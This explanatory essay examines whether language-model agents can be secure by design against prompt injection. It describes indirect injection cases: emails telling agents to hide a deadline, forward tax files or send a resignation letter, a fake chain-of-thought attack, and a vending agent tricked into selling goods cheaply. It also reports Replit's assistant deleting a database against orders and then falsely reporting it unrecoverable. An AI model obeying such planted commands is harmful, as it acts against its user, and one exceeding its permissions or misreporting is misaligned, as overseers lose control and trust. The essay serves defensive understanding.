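# Can AI agents built on language models be made secure by design?

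## How language-model agents read instructions and data

An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, so its output causes actions such as sending mail, running code or buying a train ticket. Companies now sell agents that sort a person's inbox, browse the web and write software. The model receives its owner's instructions and other people's text in the same form and through the same channel, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop it from acting on commands that a stranger has placed in that text. This weakness, which ordinary programs mostly lack, allows an attack called prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted party as an instruction.

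### Tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are whole short words or pieces of longer ones. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses them. Software first converts the text into tokens, each represented by an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then calculates how likely each entry is to come next. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the pick is partly random, the same input can produce different answers, and an attack that fails once may work on the second try.

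In symbols, for a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ the model computes

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

and the whole answer comes from repeating that one step. The expression has a place for every token and no place for the token's author. If the four-hundredth token came from the owner of the agent and the four-hundred-and-first from a swindler, that fact can affect the result only if something else in the sequence gives it away.

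A program that only continued text would be of little use as an assistant, so developers train it further, until the most likely continuation of a request is text that carries it out. The same training also creates a security risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that models follow whatever instructions reach them, whether from the operator or another source.

The context window is the single sequence of tokens, from every source, that the model reads before it answers. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum combined length of that sequence and the answer.) In an agent, it typically holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request, the conversation so far, and the text of any web page, file or email the agent has fetched.

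Developers do label these parts. In the OpenAI interface that Codex uses, each item carries a role, and the roles rank from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" down to "assistant", which marks the model's own earlier output. The role indicates how much weight the item should have, but the label is only one more influence on the model's prediction, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such labelling as an attempt to impose the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that has neither. Security researcher Ariel Fogel likewise said in a June 2026 talk, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), that agents have no reliable mechanism to enforce a privilege boundary between the developer's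 prompt, the user's question and the content that the agent retrieves.

### The agent loop

On its own, a model can produce only text. Anthropic's documentation for its models, *How tool use works*, states that the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a mail-search tool and the words to search for. Ordinary software, operated by the developer or the model's provider, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again, including the result, and either requests another tool or answers the user.

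This cycle is called the agent loop. According to Bolin, one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and on each pass Codex keeps the old prompt intact as the beginning of the new one and appends the latest tool output. So a page the agent fetched in the second minute of a task is still in the prompt in the twentieth, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space.

In Anthropic's interface, the result of a tool call goes back to the model inside a message with the role "user", in a block marked as a tool result. The model can be trained to use that marking, but a stranger's email retrieved by a tool still arrives under the same role as the user's own request.

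### One bad email

Suppose a user asks an agent for a summary of urgent mail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this scenario in a public attack competition. The inbox holds a message about a critical deadline and what looks like a marketing email, in which an attacker has written a command to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the context window fills in this order.

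| Text added to the context window | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | The developer |
| "Summarise my urgent mail" | The user |
| A request to the mail tool for recent messages | The model |
| The messages, with the attacker's command among them | Anyone who has the user's address |
| A request to mark the deadline message as read | The model, following the attacker |
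| Confirmation that the message now counts as read | The mail software |
| A tidy summary without the deadline | The model |

The mail server stores a hostile email like any other message, and it may sit in the inbox for a week without affecting the agent. Its command reaches the model when the mail tool returns its result and the application copies the messages into the context window after the user's request. From then on, the model predicts each next token from both the request and the email.

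The request to mark a message as read is well formed, comes from the user's own agent, and carries the user's permissions, so the mail software has no basis for rejecting it. The user is protected only if the model ignores the command and carries on with the summary, or if software outside the model blocks the action. Much of the disagreement over agent security is about how reliable each of these protections is.

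The user sees only the summary. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment part of the test in their competition because people tend to look at an agent's final answer and not at the record of what it did. Most agent products keep such a record, but it is often so long and technical that few people could check it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is slightly older than language-model agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed it. It did so even when a longer prompt warned that the passage might contain such tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), after SQL injection, an older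 attack on databases. He also saw that the attack mattered commercially, because companies were building products by adding a customer's text to a prompt written in advance, and any customer could write text that overrode the prompt.

This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the application. That same month, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Strangers quickly got it to produce absurdities and mock threats, which embarrassed the startup.

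In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to touch the application. He leaves text where someone else's agent is likely to fetch it, and the agent acts on it, as with the email above. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that earlier research had assumed the attacker was the user. They showed working attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. One attack used text on a web page that was invisible to human visitors but that the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar read.

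The delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues listed are still relevant. An attacker can plant commands in web pages that a search will find or in code that programmers import, email them to the victim, hide them in an image, or trick people into pasting them in. A short first command can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. The harms they listed include data theft, fraud, false summaries and denial of service. They also described a worm, in which an assistant that reads and sends email could pass the hostile text on to other assistants. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which is almost literally true for an agent with tools.

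People often confuse jailbreaking with indirect injection. In a jailbreak, a user tries to defeat the rules that a developer has set for the model, for instance to get a recipe for napalm from a chatbot that ought to refuse. It doesn't require a third party. In an indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim.

Sources disagree on whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used threat catalogues, from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This has some logic, since both attacks work through carefully worded input. But the narrower usage, which separates the two, is more helpful for agents because, as Willison points out, developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to conclude that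 it is embarrassing for the model vendor but doesn't concern them.

### The lethal trifecta

The attacker in the email example wanted a message overlooked, but the more common worry is theft. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a hypothetical variant in which the user asks for a summary of unread mail and the hidden command has the agent forward the user's tax documents to the attacker.

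Willison calls the conditions that make such thefts possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to send data out. When an agent has all three, a stranger can write text that makes it retrieve private data and send it out. Removing any one condition prevents this particular kind of theft.

It is easy to assemble the combination by accident. A mailbox supplies two of the parts, because it holds private messages and accepts text from anyone, and permission to send mail supplies the third. Data can also leave in less obvious ways. If a tool can load an image from the web, the image's address can carry stolen data to the server that hosts it, and so can the address of a link that the user clicks. Willison reports that vendors usually fix their own products by blocking the route through which data leaves, but that they can't protect people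 who combine tools from several sources themselves. He advises those people to avoid the combination altogether.

The trifecta is best read as a rule about theft, because an agent that lacks one of its three conditions can still delete, approve or buy things, or mislead people. The agent that hid the deadline message, for example, needed no way to send anything out. David C gives a simpler case, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Fogel called the trifecta a helpful heuristic and said that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of its properties.

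### How many people use agents

The largest user figure in circulation is for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026. Over 100 million people were paying for it on consumer and business plans. Both numbers come from a company press briefing reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). People mostly use ChatGPT to ask questions, so they should not all be counted as users of agents.

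Figures for agents proper are much smaller and harder to come by. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex at more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers and not developers, which makes roughly a million people who use a coding agent for reports, spreadsheets and contracts. In the same month OpenAI counted a billion monthly users of ChatGPT, so the chatbot's public was larger by a factor of something like 200. (The comparison is rough, since one figure counts weeks and the other months, and all of them are OpenAI's own.)

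That gap may be closing. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called "dots" on its more expensive plans, and by December it had extended them to its $20-a-month plan. The number of people using a dot could therefore be as high as the 100 million paying customers, but it may be much lower. A dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It monitors connected mail and calendars, browses the web on its own cloud computer, and signs in to websites with the user's permission. It can also make purchases if the user confirms each payment. A dot that is connected to a mailbox and browses the web would seem to meet all three of Willison's conditions in normal use.

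The line between chatbots and agents is not sharp. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, people increasingly ask ChatGPT about health, finance and products, and it searches the web to answer them. A chatbot that searches the web reads text written by strangers, as agents do. An attacker can mostly just slant the chatbot's answer, whereas an agent with access to email and a means of payment can act in its user's name.

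### The question

Passengers board an aircraft without inspecting it because its makers had to show beforehand that it was fit to fly. Can agents built on language models come to deserve that kind of trust? And what would it take to make them secure by design, meaning that their structure makes whole classes of attack fail without anyone having to detect each attack?

There are four views on this, and many people hold more than one. David C argues that the weakness may never go away, so designers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should not use a language model where the remaining risk is too great. OpenAI also doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem, but expects that constant training against newly discovered attacks, with further safeguards around the model, can make successful attacks rare and expensive to carry out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*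 (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several American universities and other institutions, treats the model itself as an untrusted component and argues that software outside it should enforce the rules. The most demanding view is that developers should have to prove their systems safe to the standard that regulators apply to aircraft. The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* makes a related but less strict case for building in safety margins, as bridge engineers do.

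## The view that the weakness can only be managed

Web developers spent years fighting a similar attack on databases before they found a cure, and many security professionals assume that prompt injection can be cured too. David C wrote his December 2025 NCSC post to warn them against that assumption. He calls the comparison with databases dangerous and argues that the cure depended on a feature of databases that language models lack.

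### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language in which programs query a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The site's code takes the first part of a query, adds whatever the visitor typed, and adds a closing quotation mark. A visitor called Smith produces this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The database receives a single string and has to work out which characters are commands and which are a value. It does so by parsing, which means applying the grammar of SQL, and in that grammar a quotation mark shows where a value starts or stops. So an attacker types a quotation mark of his own. The parser treats it as the end of the surname and reads the rest of his text as part of the query. If he has added a condition that is true of every record, the database returns every customer's orders. Flaws of this kind, as David C notes,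 can let an attacker copy or change a whole database, and sometimes run code on the machine behind it. (A customer called O'Brien can break the same page by accident.)

A parameterised query keeps the visitor's text away from the parser. The site first sends the database a query with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this and determines what the query will do before it receives any name. The site then sends the name separately, and the database compares it with the surnames on file. If an attacker sends the quotation mark and extra condition, the database searches for a customer with that entire text as a surname and finds nobody. No one has to recognise the text as an attack, and rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

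The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s. By about 2010, when David C says the attacks peaked, many websites depended on SQL databases and few had dealt with the risk. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, a news report on his post, names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C says it took a decade of breaches to bring in the safer defaults that made the attack rare on websites, though he gives no figures. He fears the same will happen with language models, which companies are now building into most of their applications. The precedent is more worrying because developers had a fix available for most of that decade and hadn't applied it.

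### Why a prompt has no placeholder

A developer can write a prompt that looks like a parameterised query, with the words "Summarise this email" followed by a gap for the email, but the developer's software fills that gap before the model runs. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, and no earlier stage fixes the task so that the email is treated only as data. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, the guide to language-model risks that OWASP (2026) published in August also finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

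In an essay that Willison (2025) quoted, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that attackers can counter the obvious substitutes for separating instructions from data. Attackers can copy the markers that developers put around untrusted text, claim the higher rank if a model is trained to rank some instructions above others, and target a second model if developers add one. These arguments show that attackers have a response to each defense, but not how often it works, and researchers are still trying to build the separation into models themselves.

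Better labels would still leave the problem that an agent is useless unless outside text can influence it. A database can compare surnames without interpreting them, but an agent has to interpret an email to summarise it. Its owner may well say "do what Anna asks in her message", in which case the message contains the instructions. The designer wants outside text to influence the agent only in some ways, but English has no grammar for marking which ones.

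David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He proposes comparing prompt injection instead to a flaw that security engineers call the confused deputy.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Suppose a shared program on an office computer is allowed to write to the billing file, which clerks are not allowed to change, and it saves its reports under any file name a user supplies. If a clerk gives it the name of the billing file, the program overwrites the billing records. The program had permission to write to the file, and the clerk had permission to use the program. The fault was that the program used its own authority to carry out the clerk's request.

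Programmers can stop the clerk's trick by making the program check each file name against the permissions of whoever asked. But this works only if the program has a record of whose request it is handling, and a mail agent's request to mark a message as read comes with no such record. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A designer who accepts this stops looking for a way to clean the input and asks how much harm the deputy could do.

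### Designing for a model that attackers will fool

David C tells designers to start from the worst case. If a model's output can trigger a tool, they should ask what would happen if an attacker controlled that tool directly. For a recruiter's scoring system, the worst outcome is that an unsuitable candidate gets an interview. For an agent that pays invoices, it is much more serious. The designer can work this out without knowing how an attacker would word the injection.

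He then recommends a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to the privileges of that party. A stranger can put a message in someone's inbox and do nothing else there, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should be unable to delete, forward or mark anything. This is a cruder form of the repair to the clerk's program. The software can't tell whose request it is handling, so it assumes that the request came from the least trusted party whose text is in the context window. If the window holds text from k parties, and party i has the set of permissions Pᵢ, a strict version of the rule leaves the agent with

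P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

which contains only the actions that every one of those parties may take.

The restriction has to last as long as the injection stays in the agent's context. Schneier and Raghavan point out that when an agent condenses a long conversation, the summary can include the injection. Clearing the context removes the injection, but it also removes the information the agent needs for its task.

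The rule would have stopped the agent from marking the deadline message as read in the inbox where an attacker tried to hide a deadline. The agent could still have left the deadline out of its summary, since writing a summary takes no special privileges. The rule would also have hindered the owner if she had asked the agent to read her newsletters and then file them. According to The Record, the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

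Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is looser. As Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes it, an agent may have any two parts of the lethal trifecta on its own, and needs a person's approval to combine all three. That puts a lot of weight on the person. Willison reports a study, published by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers were working with a coding agent when a clearly dangerous command appeared among the actions they had to approve. Only 13.6% of them refused it. (Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval at the time, but Willison also thinks that people asked to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention.)

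Limiting an agent's privileges is useful even without an attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, then falsely reported that the data was unrecoverable. OWASP's June 2026 report on agents, summarised by Help Net Security, notes that an attacker would exploit the same permissions that made this accident possible.

David C also wants developers to log the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their failed attempts can leave traces, such as tool calls that the software rejected. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) treat injection as the first of seven steps, so continued monitoring gives defenders who miss it later chances to stop the attack. After the injection, the attacker gains privileges, explores the system, makes his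 access persist, takes remote control, spreads to other systems and finally carries out his goal.

Some attacks are much shorter than that. Stealing a tax document takes one file search and one outgoing email, and a log would record the theft after the document had gone. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, therefore called for monitoring that works at the speed of the agents and can stop them automatically, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

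These measures will not be enough for some uses, and David C suggests keeping language models out of those. Willison advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. Schneier and Raghavan suggest in their IEEE Spectrum essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant, they would choose fast and secure, with an agent trained narrowly on food orders that passes anything else to a manager. Such an agent might well be safe enough, but it would do much less than the general assistants companies now sell.

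### Where the advocates differ

All of them would restrict what the agent can do, but they disagree about measures that only lower the odds of a successful attack. David C finds some of these worthwhile, such as marking external text so that the model is less likely to act on it. He is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their commands, and he warns buyers against any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. Willison is more sceptical of defences that themselves rely on a model. When Anthropic added a second model to approve or block its coding agent's actions in March 2026, he remained unconvinced, because such a check can give different answers to the same case. He prefers to have ordinary software enforce fixed limits on access to files and network connections.

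OWASP's 2026 guide advises developers to build the system around a model so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", it tells them, in a passage quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

The data behind the guide fit this view less well. OWASP ranked the risks by combining a vote among practitioners, weighted at three quarters, with public records of 7,714 incidents, of which it could classify 6,639. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on the incident count alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection so hard that few clean examples reach a public database. The low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the risk, and the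 count alone can't show which explanation is correct.

### How much the argument proves

The fact that a language model only predicts the next token doesn't show that it can't learn to ignore strangers' commands nearly all the time. Models do everything by predicting tokens, including what they do reliably, such as answering in French whenever a user asks for it.

Schneier and Raghavan's restaurant example counts against their own view. A customer orders a burger and then tells the cashier to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The cashier hears both requests through the same window, in the same voice, and refuses the second. The essay attributes this to instinct, social norms, workplace training and a habit of pausing when something feels wrong. Whatever the explanation, receiving every request through a single channel doesn't make people hopelessly gullible. The essay calls prompt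 injection "unsolvable", but it also says that scientists don't know how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second is easier to defend.

The argument still shows that a language model lacks the kind of guarantee a parameterised query gives. Anyone who understands the query can see that the attack on it will always fail, whereas people can only observe that attacks on a model have failed so far. Willison describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the developers' training is making attacks much harder, but he said it didn't guarantee that a more sophisticated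 attack would fail. His caution is justified, because even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, no successes in 6,000 would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 2,000.

Schneier's position has shifted. In a May 2024 passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, he expected that some researcher would eventually separate a model's data from its commands. By August 2025, in a remark that Willison (2025) quoted, he was saying that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". In July 2026 he wrote about a model that had beaten its rivals on a test of indirect injection, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). He said that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting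 much better at blocking it in specific cases".

A reader commented under the post that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks and didn't prove his claim of impossibility, and that other model architectures might do better. Schneier's unqualified "impossible" does go further than the IEEE Spectrum essay, which left the question open for models that take commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

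His concession about specific cases fits the rest of his view, since the share of attacks that succeed can fall a long way even if no one can promise it will reach zero. It also fits David C's approach, because with better blocking, some uses he would have ruled out become tolerable. It is harder to reconcile with Willison's advice never to combine the three parts of the trifecta, because someone might reasonably accept a small enough risk in exchange for an agent that handles all her mail.

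Much then depends on what companies do as attacks become rarer. If attacks succeed a tenth as often, and companies respond by giving their agents access to ten times as much, the expected loss stays the same. Willison has taken up a warning about this from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who calls it the "normalization of deviance". Diane Vaughan coined the term for organisations that ignore a safety rule, get away with it, and come to treat the lapse as normal, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the standard example. Rehberger thinks that AI companies are already mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

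## The view that training can make attacks rare enough

The AI companies Rehberger criticises don't claim to have solved prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access). The company wants people to trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security. Such a colleague still sometimes falls for a good trick, but employers accept this because it seldom happens and they can usually limit the damage.

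The case is economic. Suppose that devising a working attack costs F, that each use of it costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that a success is worth G to the attacker. If he can use the attack N times before the developer repairs the weakness, he makes a profit only when

N(pG − c) > F

Training a model to resist injections lowers p and makes new attacks harder to find, which raises F. Quick repair lowers N. The attacker may give up long before p reaches zero. Google argues along the same lines about Gemini, its family of models, saying that layered defences push attackers towards methods that need more resources or are easier to spot. (This works less well on attackers who aren't after money. A foreign intelligence service may happily run at a loss.)

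### Ranking the sources of instructions

Role labels in a prompt affect a model's behavior because developers train the model to respect them. OpenAI calls the resulting order of priority the instruction hierarchy, and text returned by tools ranks lowest in it. The training uses conversations in which messages of different rank conflict, and it rewards the model for following the higher-ranked message.

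A shop's standing instructions might forbid discounts above 10%. A customer asks the shop's agent for 50% off, and a product page that the agent fetches contains a command to give the item away. The agent should refuse both and go on helping the customer. A harder case is an owner who tells her agent to do what a message from Anna asks. The message has no authority of its own, but the owner's instruction gives it some, and the model must judge how much. The instruction presumably covers a request to move a meeting but not a request for the owner's passwords.

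The ranking also helps control when an agent must ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its GPT-5.6 models, explains that OpenAI puts its rules on this in the system message and that other developers can add their own at the next level down. Because the model has learned to obey those levels, OpenAI can change its rules quickly if it finds a problem.

Schneier and Raghavan predicted that attackers would respond to such a ranking by claiming a higher rank, and one of OpenAI's own test programs found an attack that does something close to that. In this "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attack, the hostile text poses as the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that these attacks reached success rates of 95% or more against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. That is a big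 improvement, but an attack that OpenAI knows about and has trained against may still work fairly often.

### Training against automated attackers

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. People do it well but too slowly to produce enough attacks to train a model on, so developers have built models that write them. Attacks by indirect injection were hard to automate because an attacker may want almost anything, even something as harmless as a reply in the wrong language, and no single grader could recognise every kind of success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) dealt with this by automatically generating the rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

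Google DeepMind (2025) had a program write injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini 2.5 on a large set of them to ignore the hidden command and carry on with the user's request. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the simulated attacker doesn't know the user's conversation in advance, so an injection has to extract private details from whatever conversation it lands in. One type of attack keeps rewriting an injection and discarding the versions that fail. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Those models are old now, but the result shows that the first round of such training was still far from making attacks rare.

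In 2025, OpenAI built an automated attacker to find injections that worked against its Atlas browser agent. The attacker sent a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the agent against it and returned a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft, several times if necessary. It had an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders. In one attack it found, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this kind and gave it to all Atlas users.

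GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a stronger attacker. OpenAI trained it on a scale comparable to some of its largest runs for turning a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-Red learns by playing against a group of defending models. It controls one part of each scenario, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and gets a reward when its text makes a defender fail. To get a reward, the defenders must both resist the attack and finish the user's task, because a model could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6 and reports that the model's general abilities didn't suffer.

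OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described and tested GPT-Red on them against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and human testers did so in 13%. OpenAI also tried it on Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got Vendy to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

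Anthropic also trains its Claude models on injections planted in simulated web pages, but it puts more weight on human testing. When it released Opus 4.5, it wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI found the opposite in its comparison. Anthropic may well have been right at the time, since GPT-Red is newer and OpenAI gave it an unusual amount of computing power.

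GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI measured this on scenarios it had kept out of training, but Sol had trained against the same attacker, so it would probably fail more often against an unfamiliar one.

### Scanning inputs and actions

Developers also put classifiers around the model. These are programs, usually smaller models, that label content as hostile or harmless. Anthropic uses them to scan all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context window, including images and page elements that might hide a command. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5, the first version of these safeguards reduced the share of successful attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%. An improved version reduced it to 1.4%.

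In some products, Anthropic now offers "auto mode", which adds a second classifier to check the actions the agent is about to take. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, because one looks at incoming data and the other at outgoing actions. If the first layer misses a share *a* of attacks, the second misses a share *b*, and their misses are unrelated, only *a* × *b* of attacks get past both, so two mediocre filters can together be a good one.

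But both layers may well miss the same attacks. A politely worded injection that asks for an ordinary action could get past both, since a classifier that blocks dangerous actions is unlikely to stop an agent from marking a message as read. Scanning inputs alone also gives mixed results. In Anthropic's coding test, it cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two thirds. Against Mythos 5, another Claude model, the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40.

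Google combines classifiers with simpler measures. It removes suspicious web addresses from Gemini's output and cleans up the output's formatting codes, which blocks some of the ways an attacker could get stolen data out, even after an injection has fooled the model. These simpler measures fit the next view as much as this one. Google says it also searches continuously for new attacks on Gemini in its office software to strengthen these defences.

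### Asking before risky steps

OpenAI also designs its agents to ask the user before they complete a purchase or send an email, and it advises users to check that any information being shared is appropriate for the context. Fortune (2025) describes two related features in Atlas. In "logged out mode" the agent works without the user's account credentials, and "Watch Mode" is meant to keep the user attentive while the agent operates on a sensitive site.

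Confirmation works best when the request is plainly absurd. A user who asked for an out-of-office reply will probably notice that the email awaiting approval is a resignation letter. Willison's example of testers who mostly approved a dangerous command suggests that confirmation is less effective for technical actions. OpenAI's design also relies on the model to follow the rules about when to ask for confirmation. An injection that can make the model send an email might also make it skip that step, unless separate software holds the email until the user approves it.

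### Claude from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

The figures that follow all come from developers' tests of their own products or, in a few cases, their rivals' products. Each developer chose the scenarios, the attacks and the number of attempts. Independent tests are needed to determine whether such rates are a good measure of safety in real use.

When Anthropic measured the 8.0% and 1.4% attack success rates for Opus 4.5 in the browser, it gave its attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 on an older test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with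 ten attempts and 63% with 100.

For Opus 4.8, in May 2026, Anthropic used a harder browser test, with 129 scenarios and attacks by professional red teamers. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. This rate can't be compared with Opus 4.5's, which was about a quarter as high, because the tests were different. Anthropic did run Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which came out in July, through the same three tests, so those results can be compared. The table gives them with "thinking" on, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

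| Test and attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
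| Desktop computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Desktop computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Training accounted for most of the improvement in coding and computer use, where attack success rates fell by more than 90% with safeguards off. In the browser, auto mode had already limited attacks on Opus 4.8 to one success in 1,290 attempts. The widely quoted 0% for Opus 5 also depends on auto mode, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out. In the coding and computer use tests, the only safeguard was the classifier that scans inputs. The columns with safeguards off are the relevant ones for developers who build their own agents on the model, because, as VentureBeat noted of Opus 4.8, Anthropic supplies it to them without the protections in its own products.

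The coding rows show why a low success rate per attempt can mislead. With safeguards on, only 0.18% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but an attacker with 200 tries broke a tenth of the scenarios. That attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually do worse, since they don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and each further attempt increases the chance that someone notices. Both points are reasonable, and we can't tell from these tests which matters more. Anthropic's report also lacks the live human attacks it had included for earlier models, because the company was still setting up a public bounty for breaking Opus 5.

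Progress hasn't been steady across models either. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic acknowledged. Mythos 5 did well in coding, but in the browser test without safeguards it failed on 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Thinking improved Opus 4.8's results in coding but worsened them in the browser. Whatever training teaches these models about strangers' commands doesn't carry over consistently from one kind of task to another.

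### Claude and GPT-5.6 on the same benchmark

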